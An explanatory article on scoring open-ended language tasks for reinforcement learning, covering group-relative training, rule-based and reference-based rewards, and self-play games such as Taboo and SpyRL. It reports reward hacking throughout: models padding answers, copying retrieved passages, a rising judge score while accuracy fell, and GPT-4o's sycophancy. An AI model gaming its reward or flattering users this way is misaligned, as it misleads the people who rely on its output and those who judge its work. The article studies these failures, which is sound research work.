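# How to score open-ended language tasks for reinforcement learning

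## Why a conversation has no final score

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it late in training, after the model has learned to write by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. It works best where a computer can tell success from failure. A computer has no such test for a lot of what people want from a language model, like an explanation or a letter that is awkward to write, so someone has to decide what the reward should measure.

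### From a number to a better answer

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the basic loop with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy, the rule that turns a temperature into a choice, is more or less random at first, so the temperature swings about. After many rounds, the thermostat has learned from this reward, which a person wrote, to heat a cold room and leave a warm one alone.

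A language model is itself the policy. The prompt takes the place of the room temperature, and the whole answer usually counts as one action with one reward at the end.

The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. A training update adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens of a good answer more probable and those of a bad answer less so. A reward of 0.6 might be good on a hard prompt but poor on an easy one, so the training program needs a reward to compare it with. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a method for this called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or group-relative training. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This takes fewer computing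 resources than the older standard method, which needed a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict the expected reward.

The comparison gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean reward of 0.5. The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) calculates it by squaring each reward's distance from the mean, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Here the average is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) ÷ 4 = 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.22.

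| Reward | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.3 |

Every token of the best answer then receives the same advantage of about 1.3, and every token of the worst receives −1.3. To keep training stable, the method gives no further gain for shifting a token's probability past a set limit in one update, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

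Only differences within the group affect the advantages. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 would produce the same table, so the best of four terrible answers is reinforced as strongly as the best of four decent ones. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the group provides no learning signal. If three answers score 0.50 and the fourth scores 0.51, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.7, which is higher than any in the table. Noise of 0.01 in a judge's scores can therefore steer the training.

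Lambert describes a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation for roughly this reason. The drawback is that correct answers to hard questions then get less weight, and the model may have the most to learn from those questions. When one answer in sixteen is correct, its advantage is about 3.9 with the division and 0.94 without it.

### Go, arithmetic and everything else

In Go, the rules determine the reward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no knowledge beyond the rules. Under those rules, a finished game scores −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, and Go has only wins and losses. After eight hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, an earlier champion program. It could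 be optimized this heavily for the reward because the reward was the goal itself, so no position could count as a win under the rules but as a loss to a Go player.

Some language tasks come close to this. If a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can check whether the answer is 77. A reward that a program computes with a fixed check like this is called a verifiable reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives its usual form as 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For software, the check can be a set of tests that the code must pass. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which was trained with only such checks and a few formatting rules. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

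Thousands of different paragraphs could each be an acceptable summary of the same forty-page document. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, list summarisation of long documents among the tasks that lack a known right answer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2024), saw no equivalent in summarisation of winning the game. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, write that a good open-ended answer often has to do several things at once. Their example is the reply to a harmful request, which should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and offer something safer, so there is no single final item to check.

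A complaint to a company's support agent ends when someone stops typing. The customer may be satisfied or may have given up, and the transcript can look the same either way. *Reward Engine* (2026) says that office work such as sorting support tickets has many acceptable solutions, and that their quality depends on what the agent wrote, the steps it took and the state in which it left the company's systems.

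Persuasion is hard to score even though its goal, changing the other person's mind, is easy to state. The change happens in that person's head, perhaps weeks later, and a speaker can bring it about by lying.

### Three things a score might mean

People who ask for a "good" answer to an open-ended language task may want it to be true, to be good of its kind (as a clear summary or a tactful apology is), or to achieve its aim, such as getting a customer a refund or persuading a voter to change sides. The distinction is easy to miss in Go, because playing well and achieving the aim both mean winning, and the rules settle the facts. In language, an answer often meets one of these criteria and fails another. For example, a summary can be accurate in every sentence but leave out the main finding, and an apology can be beautifully written even if the customer never gets the refund.

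We will test every method from here on against one invented case. A model writes two replies to a friend who has put off going to the dentist for two years. Reply A is 60 words, rather plain, and true throughout. Reply B is 180 words and warmer. It mentions that the friend hates the sound of the drill and offers to come along, but it also falsely claims that most people who skip check-ups for two years lose a tooth.

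Which one won?

If the score measures truth, A wins. If it measures quality as a letter to a friend, many readers would pick B, though a reader who likes short letters might not, and one who spots the false claim may think a good friend doesn't frighten people with made-up statistics. If it measures success in getting the friend to book an appointment, nobody knows yet. B might succeed because of its kindness or because of its false claim, or the tooth-loss line might alarm the friend so much that they put off the appointment for another year.

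Combining the meanings into one score still requires a decision about how to combine them. Suppose A scores 1.0 for truth and 0.4 for warmth, while B, with one false claim in five, scores 0.8 for truth and 1.0 for warmth. B wins on the averages, 0.9 to 0.7, but if any false claim caps the score at 0.1, A wins. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for a model that builds small web applications. Code that fails a basic check scores 0, an application that crashes when it runs scores 0.1, and only a working one can score between 0.2 and 1.0, so attractive design can't make up for a crash. That is easy to accept for software, since nobody wants an application that doesn't run, but deciding whether one false sentence should outweigh the kindness in the rest of a letter takes a judgment about letters that the arithmetic can't supply.

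The choice between averaging and capping matters more than the gap between 0.7 and 0.9 suggests, because in a group of two the formula above always gives the winner an advantage of +1 and the loser −1, however close their scores. Every token shares its answer's advantage, so the averaging rule makes both the false sentence about tooth loss and the offer to come along more probable, while the capping rule makes both less probable. Some of this will even out over thousands of groups, as warm and truthful letters turn up and win, but the model will still move towards whatever the score rewards.

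### Proxies and reward hacking

When people can't measure the quality they want, they measure a proxy, which is something that usually goes with it. Length might be a proxy for letters like these, since the longer ones among the first hundred that the model writes may well be more thoughtful. But a model rewarded for length will soon produce 600 words of padding. Raising the reward without raising the quality it stands for is called reward hacking.

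Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking and asked whether a safe proxy could exist. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. If every possible policy is allowed, an imperfect proxy can have this property only if one of the two reward functions is constant. A constant proxy gives every answer the same score, so a model can't learn from it, and a constant true reward means that no answer is better than any other.

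That theorem is about what could happen. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round, but as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, this doesn't settle whether the policy that training finds will do well or badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice, in which a proxy is a reward that correlates with the true one on the behaviour of some starting policy. Optimising the proxy can break the correlation and leave the true reward lower than it was at the start, as happened with the padded letters. The paper suggests penalising the policy for moving far from the behaviour on which the correlation held.

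Experiments show that the danger is real. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker language model as the judge, and held back the correct answers to check the results. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Without an answer key, they would have seen only the rising reward. DeepSeek's researchers met the same problem with general requests, which they scored with reward models, networks that predict which answer people would prefer. They used that reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

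In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model so agreeable that it replied with admiration when a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert's explanation for this kind of behaviour is that preference data can give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes another problem, the fluent but low-quality text that models tend to produce when they train without a reliable check, which many readers know as "AI slop".

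### Six places to get the number

Researchers hold six main views on where the reward for open-ended language should come from. The strictest is that reward should come only from rules a program can check, even for prose. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, look for keywords from a reference answer and run small programs that test length and format. Others would turn language tasks into games whose rules decide a winner, so that self-play might work for conversation as it did for Go. The approach behind ChatGPT's original success trains a reward model on people's choices between answers. Another option is to have a language model judge each answer against written criteria. Supporters of debate want two models to argue before a judge, where one gains what the other loses, so that the critic is rewarded for exposing a false claim about tooth loss. The remaining view bases the score on the measured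 effect on the listener, which in the friend's case could mean finding out whether the appointment happened.

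## The view that only rules a program can check should give reward

A program that counts words or searches for a phrase takes almost no compute, and it always gives the same text the same score. Anyone who can read code can see why one text outscored another. People who want rewards to come only from such rules can accept that the rules miss some of what makes prose good. They can still argue that a language model in training will learn to exploit any flaw in its reward, and that a crude measure people understand is easier to fix than a subtle one nobody can read.

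Using rules saves a little computing time. Jiang and colleagues timed one training step at 122.4 seconds with rules, 128.9 with a judge model and 131.6 with a reward model. A step with random numbers as rewards took 121.6 seconds, so the rules added less than 1%.

Consistency is probably a stronger argument for fixed rules. A fixed rule gives identical answers identical scores, whereas noise in a judge's scores can steer group-relative training. But rules often give every answer in a group the same score, and the model then learns nothing from them. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a paper on a model that analyses tumour images, this happens separately for each part of the reward, so the format check has no further effect once every answer passes it.

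The benefit of a readable rule shows in *ZeroSearch* (2025), a project that trained language models to use search. The researchers first rewarded exact matches with a known answer, and the model started writing very long answers to raise its chance of including the right words. They could find the fault in the rule itself, and they replaced it with a formula known as F1:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

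If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, and a ten-word answer that includes it scores 2 ÷ 11, or 0.18.

### Length, required content and overlap

The simplest rules cover length and format. *MedPsy* (2026), on small medical models, applies no length penalty below a soft limit and the full penalty at a maximum length. A format rule might require one block of reasoning followed by one answer.

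Other rules require particular content. For systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, *CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes the two usual scores. One is the share of required citations that the response includes, and the other is 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the response. Developers combine them in a weighted sum.

The content rule can also give partial credit. In *MamaReason* (2026), a model proposes a diagnosis, and a program measures its overlap with the reference by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in both. An overlap of at least 0.50 earns 1, and an overlap from 0.33 up to 0.50 earns 0.70. Under those thresholds, "viral meningitis" would earn at least 0.70 when the right answer was "bacterial meningitis", even though a doctor would treat them very differently, because the two share one word out of three.

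For longer texts, researchers have mostly borrowed two measures of overlap with a reference. BLEU comes from machine translation and counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE comes from summarisation. ROUGE-1 compares single words, while ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

### Chatbots and news summaries

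Researchers tried hand-written rewards for conversation well before ChatGPT. The chatbots of the time had learned from film subtitles and tended to reply "I don't know" to almost anything. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for up to five turns, and scored each turn with a weighted sum:

reward = 0.25 × ease of answering + 0.25 × information flow + 0.5 × coherence

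To score ease of answering, the researchers listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". A separate, fixed chatbot estimated how likely each one was to come next. The term is their average negative log probability per word, so it rises as dull replies become less likely.

Information flow compares two consecutive turns by the same speaker. A neural network converts each turn into a list of numbers, and the program calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Information flow is the negative logarithm of that similarity. A speaker who repeats a turn exactly gets 0, and one whose turns have a similarity of 0.5 gets about 0.69.

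Coherence is the sum of two log probabilities, again per word. The first is for the reply given the two previous turns, and the second is for the previous turn given the reply. The second lowers the score of all-purpose replies such as "I don't know", which give hardly any clue to the question before them.

The formula was fixed, but neural networks produced the values of all three terms, so a strict supporter of rules might already object.

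The training improved conversations much more than single replies. Human judges compared the new chatbot with the version from which its training had started. They preferred the new chatbot's single replies 40% of the time and the old one's 36%, but they preferred the new one's five-turn conversations 72% of the time and the old one's 12%. The paper also reports that simulated conversations grew from 3.40 to 4.48 turns. This is weaker evidence than the human judgments, because the automatic measure ended a conversation when a speaker used a dull phrase or repeated most of a previous turn, and the reward had penalised nearly the same things.

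The chatbots also repeated themselves in a way the reward didn't penalize. In one conversation, each speaker repeatedly asked the other's age, gave the name Daniel, then claimed to be twelve and asked the other's name. The repetition penalty didn't apply because no turn resembled the same speaker's previous one. Li and colleagues could have compared turns further back, but they wrote that a hand-written reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and that ideally people would give the reward.

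Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, ran a cleaner test of overlap as a reward. They trained one model to predict the next word of reference summaries of news articles. They trained a second model further, with ROUGE-L as its reward, and a third on a mixture of both objectives. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

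| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward raised the metric but badly damaged the prose. Even relevance fell, which word overlap with a good summary might be expected to measure. For an article about a motor race, the second model's summary scored higher on ROUGE-1 than those of the other two models, but it ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." When the researchers tried ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of words, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

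Combining the ROUGE reward with continued imitation of the reference summaries produced the best summaries. The ROUGE reward was unchanged, so the improvement over using it alone came from the imitation.

Trained networks then gradually replaced formulas. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined ROUGE with rewards for covering the important points and for following logically from the article. For dialogue, *WeaSuL* (2021) scored coherence with a classifier trained to tell real replies from random or scrambled ones. By 2026, according to Jiang and colleagues, researchers often used reward models trained on people's preferences for open-ended text. Overlap metrics are still used, mainly as a rough check. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trained models to write peer reviews and rebuttals, kept BLEU and ROUGE only as secondary indicators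 because the scores depended too much on surface wording.

### Deriving the rules from a good answer

In January 2026, Jiang and colleagues published RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), which returns to scoring by rules. A language model writes the rules for each prompt before training starts, and ordinary code then does all the scoring.

For a prompt that asks how to get over a fear of the dentist, the procedure starts with three reference answers. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote these answers. The same model lists the key points that an answer must address, using only the question. For each key point, it then picks one- or two-word keywords from the references. The keywords make up about 15% of the text.

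For style, the model reads a reference and writes three to six short Python functions. Each function returns true or false after checking something measurable, such as whether the word count is within a certain range or whether the text uses bullet points. The functions are weighted, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers also ran each reference through its own checks and discarded prompts where the content and style scores were both below 0.7.

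During training, a program finds the keywords for each key point in the new answer and lists them in order of appearance. It compares this list with the reference's list:

key-point score = longest sequence shared in the same order ÷ length of the longer list

Suppose the reference's list is *fear, drill, headphones, dentist*. An answer with *fear, headphones, drill, dentist* has three entries in the same order, so it scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. An answer that goes through the full list three times matches all four but has twelve entries, so it scores 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33. Each key point's score is its best match among the three references, and the content reward is the average of these scores. The final reward is the average of content and style.

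When the researchers simply counted the percentage of keywords present, the model wrote extremely long answers to include more of them, and its average score across five tests of open-ended instructions fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The style checks on length didn't prevent this. Style supplies half the reward and several checks share that half, so if a length check carried a quarter of the style weight, failing it would lower an answer's reward by only 0.125.

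On these five tests, the full RLVRR method beat every alternative the researchers tried. The two Qwen models in the table started as plain text predictors, while the Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions.

| Training | Qwen2.5, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Imitating 10,000 references | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Imitating 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
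| BLEU as reward | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Judge model with a checklist | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

RLVRR also worked well alongside mathematics training. A model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 open-ended prompts averaged 51.9 on mathematics, the same as a model trained on 10,000 mathematics problems alone, and scored 30.7 on the open-ended tests. With a reward model for the open-ended half, the scores were 50.4 and 28.2. Repeated answers to the same prompt varied about as much after training with references as after training with the reward model.

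The rules' lead over reward models seems to depend a good deal on which model wrote the references. GPT-4.1-mini, another OpenAI model, judged three of the five tests and part of a fourth, so a policy that had learned to resemble GPT-4o-mini may have had an advantage. When Llama3-70B supplied the references and the checks instead, the 3B model averaged 28.9, almost the same as the reward model's 28.8. Using the references with rules still worked better than copying them, since imitating 10,000 of Llama's references gave only 24.8.

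The rules are also incomplete by design. The instructions for creating style checks exclude any assessment of facts, and the method has no separate check for tone.

### The work that rules create

Jiang and colleagues spent only $21.36 to have a general-purpose model write the rules for 10,000 prompts. The rules would cost far more if specialists had to write them, as they often do for the criteria that judge models use. But leaving specialists out is risky. The reward in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) ignored medical correctness, so a long, varied and wrong explanation could score well. The researchers saw no such answers in a small evaluation, and thought this was probably because the underlying model already knew enough medicine.

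Someone also has to decide how much weight each rule gets. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) trained models to answer questions about long documents. It rewarded word overlap with the passages that held the evidence and penalized overlap with the irrelevant ones. With only the reward, a model could get full credit by copying the whole document, while the penalty alone gave it no reason to use the evidence. *Learning as Conversation* (2022), a project on conversations that teach, found that rewarding coverage of the material made the conversations incoherent, while rewarding coherence left them with too little information.

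A policy can also find gaps in the rules. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) needed three conditions in its rule against a model copying its final line into its reasoning. The first covered near-verbatim phrases, the second covered shorter shared phrases when much of the line also overlapped, and the third covered sentences that repeated most of the line with small changes of wording.

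Blocking one way of exploiting a reward can lead the policy to another. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examined a reward for sentences that the source passages support. The checker was a model rather than a fixed rule, but the pattern is still relevant. Models copied sentences because copies passed more often than sentences they wrote themselves. When the researchers penalised drift from the starting model, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and emptier. When they penalised copying directly, the model declined to answer most questions.

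Even a good rule may need revision as the policy improves. In the tumour project, a strict tolerance for numerical errors gave almost no reward early in training, when the model's counts were far off, and a loose one later stopped rewarding improvement. The researchers therefore changed the tolerance during training. For tasks without such numbers, Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, train against a proxy, stop when the policy starts to over-optimise it, and collect new feedback from experts, which brings people back into a process that rules were supposed to automate.

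*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, November 2026) illustrates these drawbacks together. Nagori trained models that answer questions from retrieved passages. Developers often assess such systems with judge models that have no answer key, and Nagori used word-overlap rules, which take little compute, as stand-ins for the judges' criteria. In three model families, the models learned to copy the passages under every tested weighting that gave credit for overlap between the answer and the passage.

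Nagori then tested a common remedy, a capped penalty for bad formatting. Across six matched pairs of training runs, the copying rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 with only a cleaning step. A plausible reason is that published sentences are already tidy, so copying them is an easy way to avoid the penalty.

On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the trained models averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model. Only answers that a model stated itself counted, so a model that pasted in a passage and never answered got no credit, while one that answered before copying was still scored on its answer. The drop is still serious for anyone who wanted an answer. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74), yet a judge without an answer key would have rated the copied text as highly faithful to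 its source.

### Replies A and B under three rules

The two letters about the dentist show how much the rules fail to do. Suppose a length rule gives a score of 1 for up to 100 words, falling linearly to 0 at 200. A content rule looks for "check-up", "drill" and "come with you", and letter A contains only "check-up". An overlap rule calculates F1 against a 120-word reference letter, which shares 36 words with A and 75 with B.

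| Rule | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Required content | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Overlap with the reference | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.57 |

A scores 0.01 higher than B, which in a group of two is enough to give it the full advantage of +1. If length counts for a fifth of the score and the other two rules for two fifths each, B beats A by 0.64 to 0.49 with the same two letters.

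The content rule gives B credit for the offer to come along, but it would give the same credit to "I can't come with you". The false claim about tooth loss is a bigger problem. Changing "most" to "few" would make B's sentence true without changing the length or required-content scores, and it would change the overlap score only if the reference contained one of those two words. A programmer could ban the false sentence, but the model could write "the majority" instead, and the next letter might contain a false claim about gum disease.

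## The view that language tasks should be turned into games with a fixed winner

Few rules for scoring a letter capture what makes it good. Some researchers therefore want to turn language tasks into games that a model can win only by using language well. The rules then only have to determine who won, and nobody has to grade a sentence, just as nobody had to grade AlphaZero's moves in Go.

Games also give a model unlimited practice, because it can play against copies of itself that improve at the same rate. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models on two-player zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. Self-play kept improving the models, while training against fixed opponents failed. *GameSmith* (2026) continues this work with synthesised games. Debate is also a contest, but a judge has to decide who wins. Training on games is useful only if the skill that wins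 the game is the skill people wanted.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested self-play on Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game from 2017. Two players divide a collection of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private value for each type of item, and nobody can score more than 10 points. The players exchange messages, and then each secretly submits a list of the items it wants. If the two lists add up exactly to the collection, each player scores the value of the items it listed. Otherwise both get zero.

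Suppose there are three books, two hats and one ball. Ana values a book at 1, a hat at 2 and the ball at 3. Ben values books and hats at 2 each and the ball at 0. If Ana takes the hats and the ball and Ben takes the books, she has 7 points and he has 6. Liao and colleagues could make the game friendlier or more hostile by changing one weight, *w*:

reward = own points + *w* × the other player's points

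| Version | *w* | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly competitive | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Mixed | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Cooperative | 1 | 13 | 13 |

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already well behind GPT-4, played 500 games against itself in each round of training. The researchers then trained it to imitate the dialogues with above-average scores, for up to ten rounds. Afterward, people hired through an online work platform played the mixed and cooperative versions with it.

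| Version and partner | Average score before | Best score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, with itself | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Mixed, with people | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative, with itself | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 |

These gains are big, but they came mostly from reaching a deal more often. In the mixed version, the untrained model reached a deal with itself in 6.8% of games, and the trained one in 96.4%. When mixed games with people ended in a deal, scores had almost no correlation with the amount of training (−0.04). The model had learned to follow the rules and to stop inventing items, which is useful, but it hadn't become a better negotiator. Imitating 300 games between humans raised its score against people to 4.8, about the same as after ten rounds of self-play.

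The strictly competitive version, which is the closest to Go, failed. The model learned to list what the *other* player should receive instead of what it should receive itself. Two copies of the model can still agree, because both lists are reversed. People don't write their lists that way, and in preliminary games with them the model failed to reach a deal about 95% of the time.

This looks odd, because the strictly competitive version is the one theory covers. In certain two-player zero-sum games, self-play is guaranteed to reach an optimal strategy if the model and the computing budget are large enough. A model with such a strategy is assured of a minimum result against any opponent, even if it has only played itself in training. But ten rounds of imitating a small number of successful games fall well short of those conditions.

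The strictly competitive version of the game wouldn't have taught the model to talk, because a player can play it perfectly without any conversation. A player who claims every item can never lose. If the other player asks for anything, the lists clash and both get zero. If the other player asks for nothing, the first player takes everything.

Cooperative talk has no such guarantee, because the right move depends on the partner's habits. Two copies that both reversed their lists could earn the top cooperative score in every practice game and still score zero with the first person they met. Most conversation is cooperative in this sense. For example, someone who explains a bus route wants the listener to get on the right bus.

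GPT-3.5 avoided this trap in the cooperative version. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, and its scores with people had begun to fall before the tenth. *IB-RL* (2026) still trains dialogue agents on the game, using only a player's own points as the reward.

### The hidden word

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter contest called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without realising. If the word is "bread", the attacker might ask what the defender puts in the toaster, but may not say "bread". The defender tries to work out the word and can announce a guess at any time. The defender wins with a correct guess and loses by guessing wrong or accidentally saying the word. If none of these happens within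 five turns, the game is a tie. A program can decide the result by searching the text for the word.

Two open models couldn't reliably follow the rules, so they first learned to imitate games that GPT-4 had played. They then went through three rounds of self-play, using words from a list of 50,000 common ones. Training reinforced the winner's side of each game, and it included ordinary instruction data so that the models wouldn't forget other skills. The table gives the geometric mean of each model's scores on eight tests, mostly of reasoning.

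| Training | LLaMA-2, 7B | Baichuan-2, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitating GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then instruction data | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then self-play with instruction data | 52.58 | 56.75 |

Self-play itself probably accounts for about 1.4 of the 3.4 points that LLaMA-2 gained, and about 1 of Baichuan-2's 2.5. Competition may have helped, since LLaMA-2's average fell to 47.79, below its starting score, when it trained on Twenty Questions, where the players aren't opponents.

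Seven of the eight tests were multiple-choice and the other required an exact answer, so the gains are little evidence of better conversation. The players also needed less communication to win as training went on, which is useful in Taboo but doesn't help with writing a letter to a friend. Cheng and colleagues warn that models could learn to cheat or bluff in such games, but didn't study whether theirs had.

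### Finding the spy

Training on Taboo helps a model's writing only if the skill carries over. In *From RLVR to RLSVR* (July 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues tried to avoid relying on this transfer by making the writing task itself the game. Their method, SpyRL, borrows from a party game in which one player secretly has different information from everyone else.

For summarisation, five players receive the same government report, but a program chooses one of them as the spy and blanks out a continuous 20% of that player's copy. Each player writes a summary, then reads all five and votes for the one they think the spy wrote. The program can check every vote because it chose the spy, and a correct vote earns a reward of 1. The researchers call this a self-verifiable reward because the game's setup determines the right answer.

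The votes also determine the writers' rewards. In the formulas below, the gap is the number of votes for the spy minus the average number per civilian (a player with the full report), and *a* and *b* are fixed weights:

spy's reward = −*a* × gap

civilian's reward = *a* × gap ÷ number of civilians − *b* × (own votes − average votes per civilian)

Suppose both weights are 1, the spy gets three votes and one civilian gets two. The civilians average 0.5 votes each, so the gap is 2.5.

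| Player | Votes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spy | 3 | −2.5 |
| First civilian | 2 | −0.875 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 1.125 |

The five rewards add up to zero. Before each update, the training program subtracts the usual reward for a player's role from that player's reward, so a spy who gets three votes when spies usually get four is treated as having done well. Without this adjustment, training lowered the model's average accuracy on seven reasoning tests from 41.4% to 37.5%.

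Wang and colleagues argue that votes reflect quality because missing information shows in the writing. A civilian avoids suspicion by writing a full and clear summary, and a spy by making the best use of the information it still has. The researchers tested this in 100 summarising games and 100 story-writing games, with GPT-4o ranking the five texts in each game. Texts that drew more votes tended to rank lower.

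The training alternates between writers and voters. It switches to the writers once the voters are right about 90% of the time and rarely abstain, and back to the voters when their error rate reaches 40% or they abstain too often. Training both at once lowered average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 42.4% to 35.3%, whereas alternating raised it to 50.8%.

The researchers compared SpyRL with R-Zero and Absolute Zero, two self-play methods in which one role sets problems and another solves them. They trained a separate SpyRL model for each type of task. The first two columns below show how often GPT-4o preferred each trained model's text to text from the untrained Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

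| Training | Summaries (five datasets) | Stories (WritingPrompts) | Accuracy (seven reasoning tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 51.2% | 41.4% |
| R-Zero | 51.9% | 48.8% | 43.7% |
| Absolute Zero | 61.5% | 54.0% | 45.8% |
| SpyRL | 73.9% | 81.3% | 50.4% |

Results were similar for the larger Qwen3-8B, with SpyRL winning 75.4% of comparisons on summaries and 76.5% on stories. Human judges also preferred SpyRL's stories. Ten PhD students ranked anonymous texts for 400 prompts and put the 4B SpyRL model above the untrained one 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on the other.

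R-Zero and Absolute Zero are weak baselines for stories because both were designed for problems with checkable answers. Models trained on scores from a judge with written criteria were a stronger baseline. Against them, SpyRL's stories won 59.3% and 56.2% of the time on the two sets when the judge was Qwen3.5-27B, and 48.9% and 48.2% when it was GPT-4o. Roughly matching the models trained on GPT-4o's scores without using an outside judge is a strong result, and it saved about $900 in judging costs.

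The skills carried over only between similar tasks. The model trained on summaries won 59.1% of story comparisons with the untrained model, but the one trained on mathematics won 40.9%.

### Winning without writing better

Only half of this reward is verifiable. A program can check whether a vote named the spy, but the writers' rewards depend on whom the voters suspect, and the voters are language models reading prose. A comment in the paper's pseudocode describes the writers' rewards as "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors". The instructions for voting on stories tell the model to look for texts that are off-theme, shallow, badly constructed, unoriginal or out of step with the others. The voter is therefore a judge with written criteria, although training corrects it whenever it picks the wrong player.

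With this correction, a vote for a civilian is always wrong, however bad the civilian's summary, so training teaches the voters to stop casting such votes. If all five votes went to the spy every time, each civilian would get 1.25 in the example above, and an excellent summary would earn no more than a poor one. Civilians can learn which of their summaries are better only from the voters' mistakes. The schedule allows some of this learning, since it trains the writers while the voters are still wrong perhaps 10% to 40% of the time.

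GPT-4o's rankings don't show whether those mistakes are related to quality, because the test pooled spies with civilians. Spies had less information and drew suspicion for it, which could produce the correlation even if votes among civilians were random.

A civilian could also avoid votes by writing what the other civilians are likely to write, since the instructions treat a story that differs from the others as suspicious. An original story might then lose to a conventional one. The human rankings suggest that training didn't make individual stories less original, because the students preferred SpyRL to the untrained model for novelty in at least 80% of comparisons. But they saw only one story from each model at a time, so they couldn't tell whether SpyRL's stories had become more similar to one another.

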